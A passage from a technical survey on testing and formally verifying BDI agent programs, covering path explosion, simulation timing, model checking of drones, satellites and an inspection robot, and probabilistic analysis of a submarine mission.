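| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

Running each successful path in the last row once would take about 200 years at 1,000 tests a second, and about 18 trillion more paths end in failure. These figures are for an agent with one goal. Pursuing several goals at once multiplies them by the number of ways the steps towards those goals can be interleaved.

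Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business workflow built at the carmaker Daimler. It has 57 goals and 294,912 successful paths without recovery. With recovery, it has between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions each plan contains. The workflow's developers had reported that one of their big challenges in testing was finding context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten of their scenarios.

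Recovery also makes these agents robust. Suppose each action fails 5% of the time, each goal has three plans, and each plan above the bottom layer has three subgoals. With three layers of goals, the agent fails at its main goal 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it. Easier testing would therefore not justify turning off recovery.

The 0.81% failure rate depends on two generous assumptions, that another plan is always applicable and that actions fail independently. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan is applicable, the failure rate rises to 12.8%. Failures may also share a cause, such as a fallen drum that blocks the aisle and defeats all three plans.

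Covering every path is a very strict standard, and many paths involve an implausible number of failures. To account for this, Winikoff and Cranefield limited their count for a tree with 363 actions to runs in which at most 10% of actions fail, and about 10⁴⁸ successful paths still remained.

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard called branch coverage, or "all edges". It requires the tests to take each branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. The numbers fall enormously:

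| Actions in the BDI program | Tests for branch coverage | Tests for an ordinary program of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The last column gives the largest number of tests that an ordinary program could need if 1% of its statements handle exceptions, a proportion Winikoff took from surveys of real code. BDI programs need more tests in three of the four cases. Turning off recovery makes little difference to how many tests they need.

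Testing can still be useful even though the 2014 result rules out testing exhaustively. A team can run 141 tests in an afternoon, so skipping them would be hard to justify. But branch coverage is only a minimum, and it does little to detect conflicts. For example, a single run that completes the dust plan and then the photo plan executes every step of both without revealing the deadlock.

### Simulation and its timing

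Simulation puts the whole agent into a virtual world, where several intentions or several agents can interfere with each other. Its results depend on how the simulator divides up time. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based multi-agent systems using discrete event simulation*, ran the same agent program with three divisions. A discrete-event simulator jumps from one event to the next, and they varied what counts as one event:

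- Every agent completes a full reasoning cycle before anything else can happen. Jason's built-in step mode works in this way.
- One agent completes a full cycle, and cycles of different agents can happen in any order.
- One agent completes a single phase of its cycle (sensing, deliberating or acting), and other agents can act between the phases.

Only the finest division can show an agent acting on a reading that went out of date while the agent was deliberating. The coarser divisions exclude this behaviour, even though no one has decided that it is impossible.

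The test program controlled 17 drones. A leader flew in a circle with a radius of 5 metres, and 16 followers tried to stay evenly spaced around the leader, 2.5 metres away. Baiardi and colleagues deliberately wrote a simple program that relied on the drones' cycles being closely synchronised. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random starting positions.

With the coarsest division and one cycle a second, the drones held their formation well. With the finest division and the same average rate, they drifted much further from their ideal positions, and they coped only at two cycles a second. When the timing of each drone's cycles also varied, the middle division began to show errors too, but it still understated them when the cycle rate was barely adequate. A developer who used only the coarsest simulation would have approved a program that fails once the drones run independently.

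Baiardi and colleagues then ran the same code outside the simulator, with each agent as a separate thread on a desktop computer. The formation error did not settle towards zero, and was comparable to that in the finest simulation. This supports their claim about scheduling. However, they did not test real drones. Software still calculated the drones' positions and delivered their messages, so the experiment provides no evidence of how well the simulator represents wind, radio interference or positioning errors. The effect was probably much larger because they chose a program that is sensitive to timing.

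Their method places two requirements on the programmer. The agent must get the time and any random numbers through an interface that the simulator controls, not directly from the computer. Otherwise, a run that reveals a fault may be impossible to reproduce for debugging. The plans tested must also be the ones the robot will use, because translating them for the simulator can add or remove errors.

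### Exploring every state

Exhaustive exploration builds a model of all possible runs, whereas even a very faithful simulation samples only some of them. By default, CAN-verify uses this model to check whether a task succeeds in every run, succeeds in at least one, fails in every run, or fails in at least one. The user can also use a restricted form of English to add requirements about beliefs.

The tool found that the drone with the dust and photo plans does not always succeed at its task. Xu and colleagues suggest confirming the cause by making the agent finish one plan before starting the other. With that one-line change, the drone succeeds in every run.

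The result holds only for the initial beliefs the programmer supplies. CAN-verify can check several sets of initial beliefs, such as a patrol robot starting on either floor of a building. But the time needed to build the model grows exponentially, and it rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours as Xu and colleagues added floors to the building. The underlying CAN model by Archibald and colleagues also assumes that no plan calls itself, because recursion could create infinitely many states.

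The world can change while the agent is working, and a check that leaves this out may miss serious faults. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* adds a model of the surroundings that can change at the start of each reasoning cycle. Its example is a drone that searches an area until it detects an object and then returns to base. If the weather turns harsh, the drone should park and wait. The requirement is that it never returns in harsh weather, and the model checker found two ways to break it:

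1. The drone is parking because of the weather when an object comes into view. The detection satisfies the success condition of the search, so the agent abandons the wait and flies home.
2. The weather turns just after the drone detects an object. The step that sends it home has no condition about the weather, so it leaves anyway.

Archibald and colleagues corrected the first fault by adding "the weather is not harsh" to the search's success condition, and the second by making the return flight a goal that the agent can interrupt. The new design met the requirement, but it has 282 states instead of 167 and took 129 seconds to build instead of 54. A reviewer could easily miss both faults when reading the original five plans, because each occurs only if the world changes at a particular moment.

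Both designs can also run forever, either because there is nothing to detect or because the weather turns bad every time the drone is about to leave. An engineer has to decide whether such a run reveals a fault in the plans or only an unrealistic sequence of events that the model allows.

The method covers only the environments its model allows, although the researchers describe it as covering all possible environments. In this model the agent perceives everything correctly, and harsh weather ends once the drone has waited. The flight home is an indivisible action, so the weather cannot change during it. A search that visits every state can therefore still miss a fault if the model makes a wrong assumption about the world. It can also miss a fault if nobody wrote down the requirement that the fault violates. Both risks remain when the agent's actual code is checked instead of a model of it.

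### Choosing which intention to advance

A designer can also prevent conflicts by controlling which intention the agent advances. The simplest rule finishes one intention before starting the next. Round robin, the default in many BDI languages, executes one step of each in turn. The two earlier examples need opposite rules:

| Rule | Drone with dust and photo plans | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| one plan at a time | both plans finish | one plan fails |
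| round robin | deadlock | both plans finish |

This is true whichever plan goes first. Most languages let the programmer override the default, but Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2021) note in *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information* that it is difficult to anticipate every conflict.

A rule against pursuing incompatible goals together can leave an agent stuck. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) considers an agent that adopts a goal only if it is compatible with its current intentions, and never drops its only intention. Suppose that intention is to stay at the dock, and the goal it now wants most is to leave. It cannot adopt the new goal while it holds the old intention, which it cannot drop because it has no other. The paper adds a separate procedure to resolve this deadlock.

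If a goal-plan tree records what each step needs and changes, a program can work out before the agent runs which conditions a goal will definitely need or affect and which it only might. The agent can then delay an intention that isn't safe to advance. This works less well for large plan libraries, because when a goal can be achieved in many ways, few of its needs and effects are definite.

Yao and Logan's scheduler, called SA, looks ahead instead. In each reasoning cycle it goes through these stages many times:

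1. It starts from the current state and follows the most promising sequence of steps it has found so far.
2. It adds the steps that could come next, from any of the agent's intentions.
3. It picks one of these and simulates random continuations until every goal is complete or no step can run.
4. It scores the best continuation by the number of goals achieved, and uses the score to update its estimates for the steps that led there.

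The agent then executes the step with the best score. SA breaks ties by choosing schedules in which the goals take similar amounts of time. In a rapidly changing environment, SA gives first priority to intentions with low coverage, because a change is more likely to leave them without an applicable plan.

Yao and Logan compared SA with round robin, first in first out, and schedulers based on need-and-effect summaries or on coverage. They used artificial problems and a simulated lift that carries passengers, in both static and changing environments. SA achieved more goals, achieved them in more consistent times, or both. Yao and Logan describe its extra computational overhead in these scenarios as modest.

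Random continuations include many obviously bad ones, and with too little computing time the results can be unstable. Yao, Alechina and colleagues reduce the waste by estimating beforehand how likely two plans are to conflict. Take this plan for the inspection robot:

```
drive(c); raise_mast; measure(c); send_report
```

The belief `at(c)` is "fragile" from the first step, which makes it true, through the third, which requires it. This covers three of the four steps, so the belief's fragile ratio is 3/4. In the plan `drive(dock); charge`, one of the two steps makes `at(c)` false, so the establishing ratio for its negation is 1/2. High values of both ratios indicate that mixing the plans is risky.

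Calculating the ratios exactly for a whole goal-plan tree is NP-hard, so the researchers estimate them from sampled runs before deployment. In their tests, this reduced the number of simulations the agent needed while running.

SA maximises the number of goals achieved and gives them equal weight. It would therefore choose a schedule that achieves nine goals but never closes a leaking valve over one that achieves eight, including closing the valve. Yao and Logan say that adding priorities is straightforward, and a safety-relevant agent would certainly need them.

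All these methods also rely on the stated effects being correct. If `drive(dock)` does not list the deletion of `at(c)`, the scheduler does not detect the conflict between charging and measuring. For a small agent with a few known tasks, an explicit order that a model checker has confirmed seems better than a scheduler that samples at random. Search is more attractive when tasks arrive in combinations that a designer could not list.

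In *Progressing Intention Progression*, Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith called for a contest based on goal-plan trees because they found research on intention progression fragmented. *Multiagent Intention Progression with Blackbox Agents* later extended the problem to settings where other agents' programs are unknown. Each agent predicts what the others will do from an abstract version of its own program, which seems risky if the others come from a different manufacturer. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, another later extension, does without goal-plan trees and lets a programmer combine handwritten plans with behaviour learned by trial and error.

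### Plans written by software

The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes systems that construct a new plan when no existing one works, or that find a way to make an existing plan's precondition true. Agent languages long left out such planning because it takes a lot of computation.

*Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes an agent that calls a planner only when its library has no plan that achieves the goal, suits the current beliefs and meets the deadline. The agent adopts the new plan and adds it to the library. This could keep the inspection robot from being stranded when its dock is occupied. But the library then contains plans that nobody reviewed, and any of them could conflict with the old ones. A new plan is guaranteed to reach its goal on time only if the descriptions of the actions are accurate. Even then, the plan could cause a harm that nobody ruled out in the goal or the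 preconditions.

Language models can also write plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* supports a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to use generative AI in managing an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Static analysis would reject a generated plan that calls an undefined action, but it would accept a well-formed plan that sends the agent into an aisle without checking for people. If the same model writes the tests, they may not include people either. A person should therefore write the safety requirements independently of the model.

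When software writes the plans before deployment, engineers can check them the same way as handwritten ones. There is much less time to check a plan that the agent creates during a mission. Building the model of the corrected search drone took 129 seconds for only seven short plans, and a robot facing a blocked aisle may not be able to wait that long. The robot could instead restrict new plans to harmless actions, call the operator, or run the plan under a safety shield that blocks forbidden steps.

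## Proving that the agent's decisions meet a safety requirement

To prove that an agent's decisions are safe, someone must first turn a hazard into a requirement that a tool can check. Benjumea and colleagues did this for the Scout Mini inspection robot, then checked the requirement with two formal proofs, a simulation and a laboratory test.

In the Safe-ROS architecture, the navigation software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework that passes messages between robot programs. The Gwendolen agent belongs to a separate safety system made up of safety instrumented functions, the nuclear and chemical industries' term for components that take a specific action when they detect a specific hazard. The agent is the only such function in the prototype.

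### From hazard to formula

An earlier hazard analysis of the inspection task produced the requirement that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. Its meaning changed on the way to the model checker:

| Stage | Requirement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| hazard analysis | keep a safe distance from obstacles | |
| requirement for the agent | on detecting an obstacle within 5 cm, stop immediately | a fixed distance replaces "safe", whatever the robot's speed |
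| structured English | whenever `too_close`, the agent shall eventually satisfy `stopped` | "eventually" replaces "immediately" |
| temporal logic | □(too_close → ◇ stopped) | only the notation |
| model checker's input | □(B too_close → ◇ B stopped) | the agent's beliefs replace the facts |

The structured English comes from the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Each sentence has slots for the scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response, but only the component and response are required. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic automatically, which avoids mistakes in writing formulas by hand. It also fills some empty slots with default values. The default timing is "eventually", so an engineer who forgets that slot gets a very weak requirement. FRET accepts explicit time limits, but Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker for Safe-ROS, does not.

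A proof of the last formula is therefore a long way from a proof that the robot keeps a safe distance.

### Checking the agent's code

AJPF runs the agent's actual Gwendolen code on a modified Java virtual machine, which can save a state of the program, return to it and try a different continuation. A check has four steps:

1. The engineer replaces the robot and its sensors with a verification environment, a short Java class that generates percepts at random.
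2. At each random choice, AJPF follows every outcome instead of picking one.
3. It compares each run with the opposite of the requirement.
4. If a run matches the opposite, AJPF reports that run as a counterexample. If it has explored every reachable state without finding one, the requirement holds.

Luckcuck and colleagues point out that all this happens before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down in operation.

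AJPF confirmed that the Scout Mini's agent meets the requirement. Benjumea and colleagues do not report how many states it explored or how long it took, though with one plan the number was probably small. The plan is:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The plan itself adds the belief `stopped`, so the check would succeed even if a programmer had deleted `stop_moving` by mistake, and the robot would drive on. AJPF's requirement language has an operator A for the agent's latest action, so □(B too_close → ◇ A stop_moving) would be a better requirement.

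The published extract of the verification environment supplies the percept `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the full version doesn't supply it either, the agent never believes it is too close, and the requirement holds trivially because its condition never arises. Engineers can check for this by using AJPF to try to prove □¬B too_close, which states that the agent never believes it is too close. This proof should fail. If it succeeds, the original result is no evidence of what the agent does when it believes it is too close.

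### Proving the integration and testing the robot

The agent's decision has no effect unless it overrides the navigation software. In Safe-ROS, a small Python program called the interceptor sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally forwards each velocity command unchanged, but after a stop request it sends zero velocity instead.

Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the interceptor's core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each piece of code must ensure, and Dafny tries to prove it for all inputs. It automatically proved three obligations, one for each method in the model. Together they establish that the output is zero velocity if there is a stop request and equals the input otherwise.

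The proof covers a model of the Python program, and the model leaves out some behaviour that affects safety. A stop request only changes a stored value. The zero command goes out when the next navigation command arrives, and the proof sets no limit on that wait. Benjumea and colleagues also write that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but the Dafny model has no such rule. If the real interceptor works as they describe, a crashed agent or a broken connection would also let the robot resume driving. It would be safer for the agent to send a regular "safe to move" message, and for the interceptor to stop the robot when the messages cease.

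In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The agent intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's paths away from unsafe areas, but the agent still intervened several times. In the laboratory, the researchers put cones and barrels in the robot's way, moved some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

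These tests included the scanner, the Python code and the wheels, which the proofs do not cover. But Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the stopping distances. Even 20 independent runs without a failure would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on the failure rate.

They also concede that a hardware cut-off could do this agent's job. The case for using a BDI agent depends on more complex responses, such as guiding the robot back to a door, which they leave to future work.

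### Beliefs in place of facts

The step from `too_close` to B too_close follows the belief-based approach of Dennis and colleagues, who aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give two reasons for this. One is that no model of the real world is exact, so a proof about real outcomes would depend on guesses buried in the model. The other is that people judge each other in this way. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option. In their notation, with I for "intends":

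B(φ ⇒ ◇ bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

AJPF verified an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. The first requires an aircraft approaching another head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right, and is written as □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)). The second requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, and the third concerns permission to taxi. Writing rules as formulas can also reveal inconsistencies between them. The first two rules, at least as worded, conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome.

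Under this approach, an agent can meet a safety requirement by failing to detect hazards. In AJPF's language, the belief operator B can only precede a simple statement, so the natural way to write the requirement is □¬B bad, meaning the agent never believes that something is wrong. An agent with no sensors satisfies this formula. Similarly, an agent that never detects another aircraft cannot break the aircraft's collision rule. The proof therefore needs separate evidence on how often the sensors miss a hazard.

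Fisher and colleagues value the distinction between an agent that knowingly creates danger and one that creates danger because its beliefs are wrong. An engineer can use it to decide whether to repair the plans or the sensors. But the distinction does not reduce the harm, and someone deciding whether to deploy the robot needs to know the risk from both causes.

### Checking a satellite against every combination of percepts

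An agent's decisions depend on what it perceives, so Dennis and colleagues check them against every combination of percepts that the agent's software can deliver. In their largest case study, satellites in low Earth orbit move into formation. Each satellite has thrusters on its x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one bursts.

A component called the abstraction engine turns continuous data such as fuel pressure into statements such as "thruster x is broken". The researchers could read the list of possible percepts from its code. In the verification environment, each percept on the list could be present or absent every time the agent acted, and AJPF explored all the possibilities. Some results from a dual-core laptop were:

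| What the check included | What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no thruster failures | it is holding its position | planning and carrying out the plan succeed | 33 | 10 s |
| thruster x can break | it is holding its position | as above, and switching fuel lines works and no break is beyond repair | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| any thruster can break | it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | planning succeeds | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
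| a leader directs four satellites into a line | the line has formed | all four satellites respond | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |

The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no percept, so ten percepts give 1,024 combinations every time the agent acts. Dennis and colleagues could not check the second result with all three thrusters breakable, because the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. The number of states is only a rough guide to how long a check takes. The leader's check had fewer than half as many states as the check with one breakable thruster but took more than twice as long, because some states require much more logical reasoning.

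The checks found errors that testing had missed, which is the best evidence that the method is worth the effort. The researchers had already run the agent on a physical test rig and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures. AJPF then found cases for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, and in another, a repaired thruster failed again. The researchers added plans for both. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another error, in which a satellite received a new destination while recovering from a fault and tried to move to two places at once.

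The checks of "every combination" had limits, however. Percepts changed only when the agent acted, as though its reasoning took no time, so the checks excluded changes that happen while the agent is deliberating. Changes with this timing disrupted the simulated drone formation of Baiardi and colleagues. The checks of several satellites also left out thruster failures, corrupted messages and malicious agents.

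A formula can also fail to match the requirement it is meant to express. Dennis and colleagues checked that the leader never assigns a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula only requires that if the satellite's position is "left", it is not both "middle" and "right", so a satellite assigned to "left" and "middle" would satisfy it. This may only be a misprint, but AJPF would accept either version. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified formulas back into natural language so that people without formal training can compare them with the original requirements.

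### What a proof of decisions leaves out

A false percept does not affect the proof, so AJPF gives the same result whether the Scout Mini's scanner works, reports dust as an obstacle or misses a barrel.

The proof also does not cover the code that produces the percept. In Safe-ROS, a line of Java compares the shortest laser distance with 0.05 metres. The verification environment replaces that code, so verification would still succeed if someone had typed 0.005 or reversed the comparison. The requirement refers to distance from the robot, but a laser measures distance from the scanner. The two match only if the scanner is at the robot's edge or other software corrects for its position.

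Delay is a further gap, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and that 0.1 seconds pass between the scanner's reading and the start of braking. These are invented figures, not measurements of the Scout Mini. The robot travels:

0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.05 m = 5 cm

The robot travels the full 5 cm before it begins to brake. If it slows at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.125 metres, or 12.5 cm, to stop. To avoid a collision, it would need a threshold of at least 17.5 cm, or a top speed of about 0.23 metres per second with the existing threshold. The agent's decision would still be correct, and its log would contain the response to `too_close` that the proof requires.

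In the prototype, the navigation software and the safety agent share one scanner and one computer, so a single fault can disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend the two systems to be independent in a final deployment, with separate processors and redundant sensors.

### Joining separate proofs with explicit assumptions

Dennis and colleagues address such gaps by proving the agent's decisions correct, obtaining separate evidence about the sensors and control system, and linking the two with written assumptions. If the agent satisfies "ψ implies φ" and engineers can show that the rest of the system satisfies ψ, then the whole system satisfies φ.

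Their search-and-rescue robot shows how this works. The robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot really finds the person, the researchers added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when both are in the same square.
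- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

Suppose the robot never sees the person. By AJPF's result, it eventually believes it has reached each square, including the person's. By the second assumption, it is then actually in the person's square, and by the first, it sees the person. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot must see the person at some point, and by the first assumption they are then in the same square. An automated prover confirmed the argument.

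The third assumption is easy to overlook, but without it the robot and the person could keep missing each other. Writing it down lets a rescue team judge whether it is realistic. The same method works for teams of robots. Dennis and colleagues checked the searching robot separately from one that lifts rubble, then combined the results by assuming that every message the searcher sends arrives. This avoids building one large model of both robots.

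Combining proofs from different tools requires care. Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera, which handles continuous motion, to prove that cars obeying certain rules do not collide. Dennis and colleagues then wrote a cruise-control agent and used AJPF to prove □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance to the car in front is safe. They assumed that other software calculates `safe` correctly.

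The AJPF proof does not cover every rule in the KeYmaera proof. The KeYmaera rules also require a moving car to brake whenever the distance is unsafe, but an agent that held its speed at an unsafe distance would still satisfy AJPF's formula. The cruise-control agent does have a plan to brake when it loses the belief `safe`, but the formula does not require it to brake.

The safety argument for the Scout Mini has similar gaps:

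| Step in the argument | Evidence in Safe-ROS | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| if an obstacle is within 5 cm, the agent receives `too_close` | laboratory tests | how often and how late the scanner and threshold code detect obstacles |
| if the agent receives `too_close`, it issues a stop command | AJPF check | a formula about the action, with a time limit |
| if the agent issues a stop command, the motors receive zero velocity | Dafny proof of a model | proof that the Python code matches the model, and a limit on message delay |
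| if the motors receive zero velocity, the robot stops before hitting anything | laboratory tests | stopping distances at different speeds and on different floors |
| if the robot has stopped, it is safe | none | an argument about where stopping is safe |

The missing time limits are the most serious problem for joining these steps, because even a perfect measurement of stopping distance is useless if the agent only has to issue the command "eventually". Benjumea and colleagues mention a possible remedy from earlier work on vehicle platoons, where researchers extracted the agent's code to check real-time properties.

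Some of the proof's assumptions will sometimes be false. For example, no engineer can guarantee that a satellite always reaches its planned position. Dennis and colleagues suggest replacing such certainties with probabilities, and a monitor can also check for broken assumptions while the robot is working. With those additions, the case for proving the decisions separately is convincing, because doing so makes a difficult problem smaller and shows which evidence is still missing, as long as nobody presents the proof as covering the whole robot.

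### Other ways to prove decisions correct

AJPF is one of several tools for proving that an agent's decisions meet a safety requirement. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) explain in *Model checking agent programming languages* that earlier work had encoded AgentSpeak by hand in the input language of a model checker. Repeating this for every agent language would be tedious and error-prone. They instead wrote a set of Java classes for building interpreters, so that AJPF can check programs in any language with an interpreter built from these classes. Whoever writes the interpreter decides at which points in the reasoning cycle AJPF registers a new state.

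Checking agent programs with AJPF can be slow. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a case in which AJPF took nine hours to check a property that the model checker SPIN checked in 65 seconds. But SPIN cannot run an agent program directly, so someone has to translate the program first, and Archibald and colleagues note that the translation from AgentSpeak came without a proof that it was correct.

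Yang and Holvoet verify the decisions of agents written in vGOAL, an agent language with explicit beliefs and goals. Their software runs the vGOAL interpreter to find every reachable state, then passes the resulting model to the established model checkers NuSMV and Storm. They prove that the model behaves the same way as the program.

The test case has three warehouse robots that carry workpieces and compete for permission to enter locations. The smallest model, with one delivery per robot, had 1,799 states. It took 90 seconds to build, and NuSMV checked it in less than 2 seconds. The largest model, with three deliveries per robot, had 45,743 states and took almost seven hours to build and 24 minutes to check. Building the model is therefore the bottleneck, and a faster model checker would hardly reduce the total time.

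Yang and Holvoet also offer a shortcut that checks each robot alone with all its goals, and then all the robots together with one goal each. Any error it finds is real, but it can't prove that there are none, because an error might occur only when several robots each pursue a series of goals.

Archibald and colleagues start from the definition of the CAN language and represent an agent as a bigraph, a mathematical diagram whose items can be nested and linked. The agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans occupy separate regions. They translate each CAN rule into one or more rewriting rules, which replace one pattern in the diagram with another. For example, executing an action removes it from the intention and changes the beliefs. They prove that every CAN rule, including those for concurrency and recovery from failure, corresponds to a finite sequence of these rewrites. The result holds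 for the program as CAN defines it, so an error in the robot's interpreter could still cause different behaviour.

Theorem proving can verify an agent without listing its states. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) does this for agents written in the language GOAL, using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The user first proves what each action does, in the form "if this holds before the action, that holds afterwards", and then derives properties of whole runs from these facts. The general framework takes about 2,400 lines and can be reused for other agents, while the proof for one simplified example agent takes another 1,100. Both require expert knowledge to write.

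Jensen assumes that only the agent can change its own beliefs and goals. This rules out percepts, so the current framework could not represent `too_close` arriving from a scanner. The proof rules also require the agent's beliefs to be consistent, and the Jason agent with two contradictory radiation reports would violate that requirement. Jensen has not formalised the step from program code to the logical description, so the proof would not reveal an error in that step.

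Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, try to close that last gap with Soda, a language that compiles the same source code both to Scala, an ordinary programming language, and to Lean, a proof assistant. They demonstrate it on simple protocols for interaction between agents and describe obstacles to using it in practice. An engineer would still have to trust that the two compiled versions behave alike.

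The approaches differ as follows:

| Approach | What it verifies | Reported scale | Effort | Scheduling it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | the agent's actual code | 16,609 states in 79 minutes | write a verification environment and formulas, then wait | the interpreter's choice of intention; in the satellite study, percepts change only when the agent acts |
| translation from vGOAL | a model generated by the language's interpreter | 45,743 states in about 7 hours 20 minutes | mostly automatic once the program is in vGOAL | each transition updates all agents together |
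| bigraphs | the program as CAN defines it | 282 states in 129 seconds for the corrected search drone | automatic once the program is in CAN, without recursive plans | intentions can interleave in any order |
| Isabelle/HOL | a logical description of the agent | no limit on states; one simplified agent | 1,100 lines of expert proof, plus the framework | every action always gets another turn later |

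The times come from different programs and computers, so they cannot be used to rank the tools. For a small safety agent like the one on the Scout Mini, AJPF seems the best choice, because speed hardly matters and AJPF checks the code that will run. A team of robots with many goals needs a faster method, and translation is more trustworthy with a proof of equivalence.

The scheduling assumption also has to match the deployed robot. A proof that covers every order of intentions also covers a robot that uses one fixed order. Jensen's assumption that every action always gets another turn is harmless when proving that something never happens, because any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies it. But it matters when proving that something eventually happens. If the robot's scheduler always puts new obstacle warnings first and the warnings keep arriving, the robot may never report a leaking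 drum, even though the proof guarantees that it eventually will.

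## Calculating the probability that a mission succeeds

A proof that a satellite reaches its position can rest on the assumption that switching fuel lines always works. In practice, actions sometimes fail, and anyone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know how often those failures will make the whole mission fail. A probabilistic model checker can calculate this from the agent's program and the failure rates of its actions.

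### Markov decision processes

The calculation starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which some steps are choices and others have outcomes with known probabilities. It consists of:

- a set of states *S*, including an initial state
- a set of actions *A*, some of which are available in each state
- a transition function δ, where δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′

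A strategy fixes which action to take in each state, so only chance affects the outcome, and every outcome has a definite probability. The query P_max=?[F φ] returns the highest probability, over all strategies, of eventually reaching a state where φ holds, and P_min=?[F φ] returns the lowest. F means "eventually", like the symbol ◇.

To answer the first query, the model checker gives each state a value *V*(*s*), the best achievable probability of reaching φ from there. The value is 1 where φ holds and 0 where no path leads to φ. For every other state:

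*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over available actions *a*, of Σ δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) × *V*(*s*′)

If the model has loops, tools usually apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) mentions variants that guarantee the accuracy of the result, and a safety argument should use one.

In one of their examples, a robot on a grid tries to move east. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6; otherwise the robot stays where it is. If it keeps trying, it eventually moves with probability 1, but the probability that it moves within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. An "eventually" query therefore overestimates the chance of success for a robot with a limited battery, and a query with a step limit, such as F^≤3, is more realistic.

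A maximum probability of 0.9 means that the robot has a 90% chance of success if it makes the best choices, whereas a minimum of 0.9 means that it has at least a 90% chance whatever it chooses.

### From an agent program to an MDP

An agent written in CAN has to choose which event to handle, which applicable plan to adopt and which intention to advance. In the earlier *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues had the programmer supply probabilities for the choice of plan and intention, so the result holds only for an agent that chooses with those probabilities. The 2025 paper by Archibald and colleagues leaves all three selections open as choices in the MDP, so the model checker can compare every way of making them.

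Each state of the MDP records the agent's pending events, its weights of evidence and its partly executed intentions. Where a CAN rule could apply in several ways, the translation makes a separate action for each. If three plans are applicable, for example, there are three actions, each of which adopts its plan with probability 1. Chance enters only when the agent executes a step in the world, such as this one:

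```
scan_high : true <- [(pipe_found, 5) ↦ 0.9, (¬pipe_found, 1) ↦ 0.1]
```

The scan has a 0.9 probability of adding 5 to the evidence that the agent has found the pipe, and a 0.1 probability of adding 1 to the evidence that it has not.

CAN-verify automates the analysis:

1. It checks the program for simple errors and translates it into a bigraph with rewriting rules.
2. A program called BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way and records each state it reaches. Rules can have relative weights, so two rules with weights 9 and 1 become outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.
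3. BigraphER labels the states in which the beliefs or results of interest hold.
4. CAN-verify turns the user's question into a formula. The question has to follow a fixed English wording, with gaps for the names of beliefs.
5. PRISM calculates the answer.

The automatic conversion in step 2 is convenient, but it can hide a typing mistake. If someone enters 9 and 2 instead of 9 and 1, the success probability becomes 9/11, or about 0.82.

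### The submarine example by hand

The main example is a robotic submarine that has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and report to its operators. Its top-level plan is:

```
inspect_pipe : thruster_functional <- find_pipe; survey_pipe; report_back
```

The submarine can carry out each stage at low, medium or high depth. "High" means close to the seabed, where the camera has a better view but seaweed is more likely to foul the thruster.

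| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability that a scan succeeds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| weight for `pipe_found` after a successful scan | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| probability that the thruster survives the survey | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| weight against `thruster_functional` if it fails | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| probability that the report arrives | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The starting pairs are (3, 1) for `thruster_functional`, (0, 3) for `pipe_found` and (0, 2) for `report_sent`.

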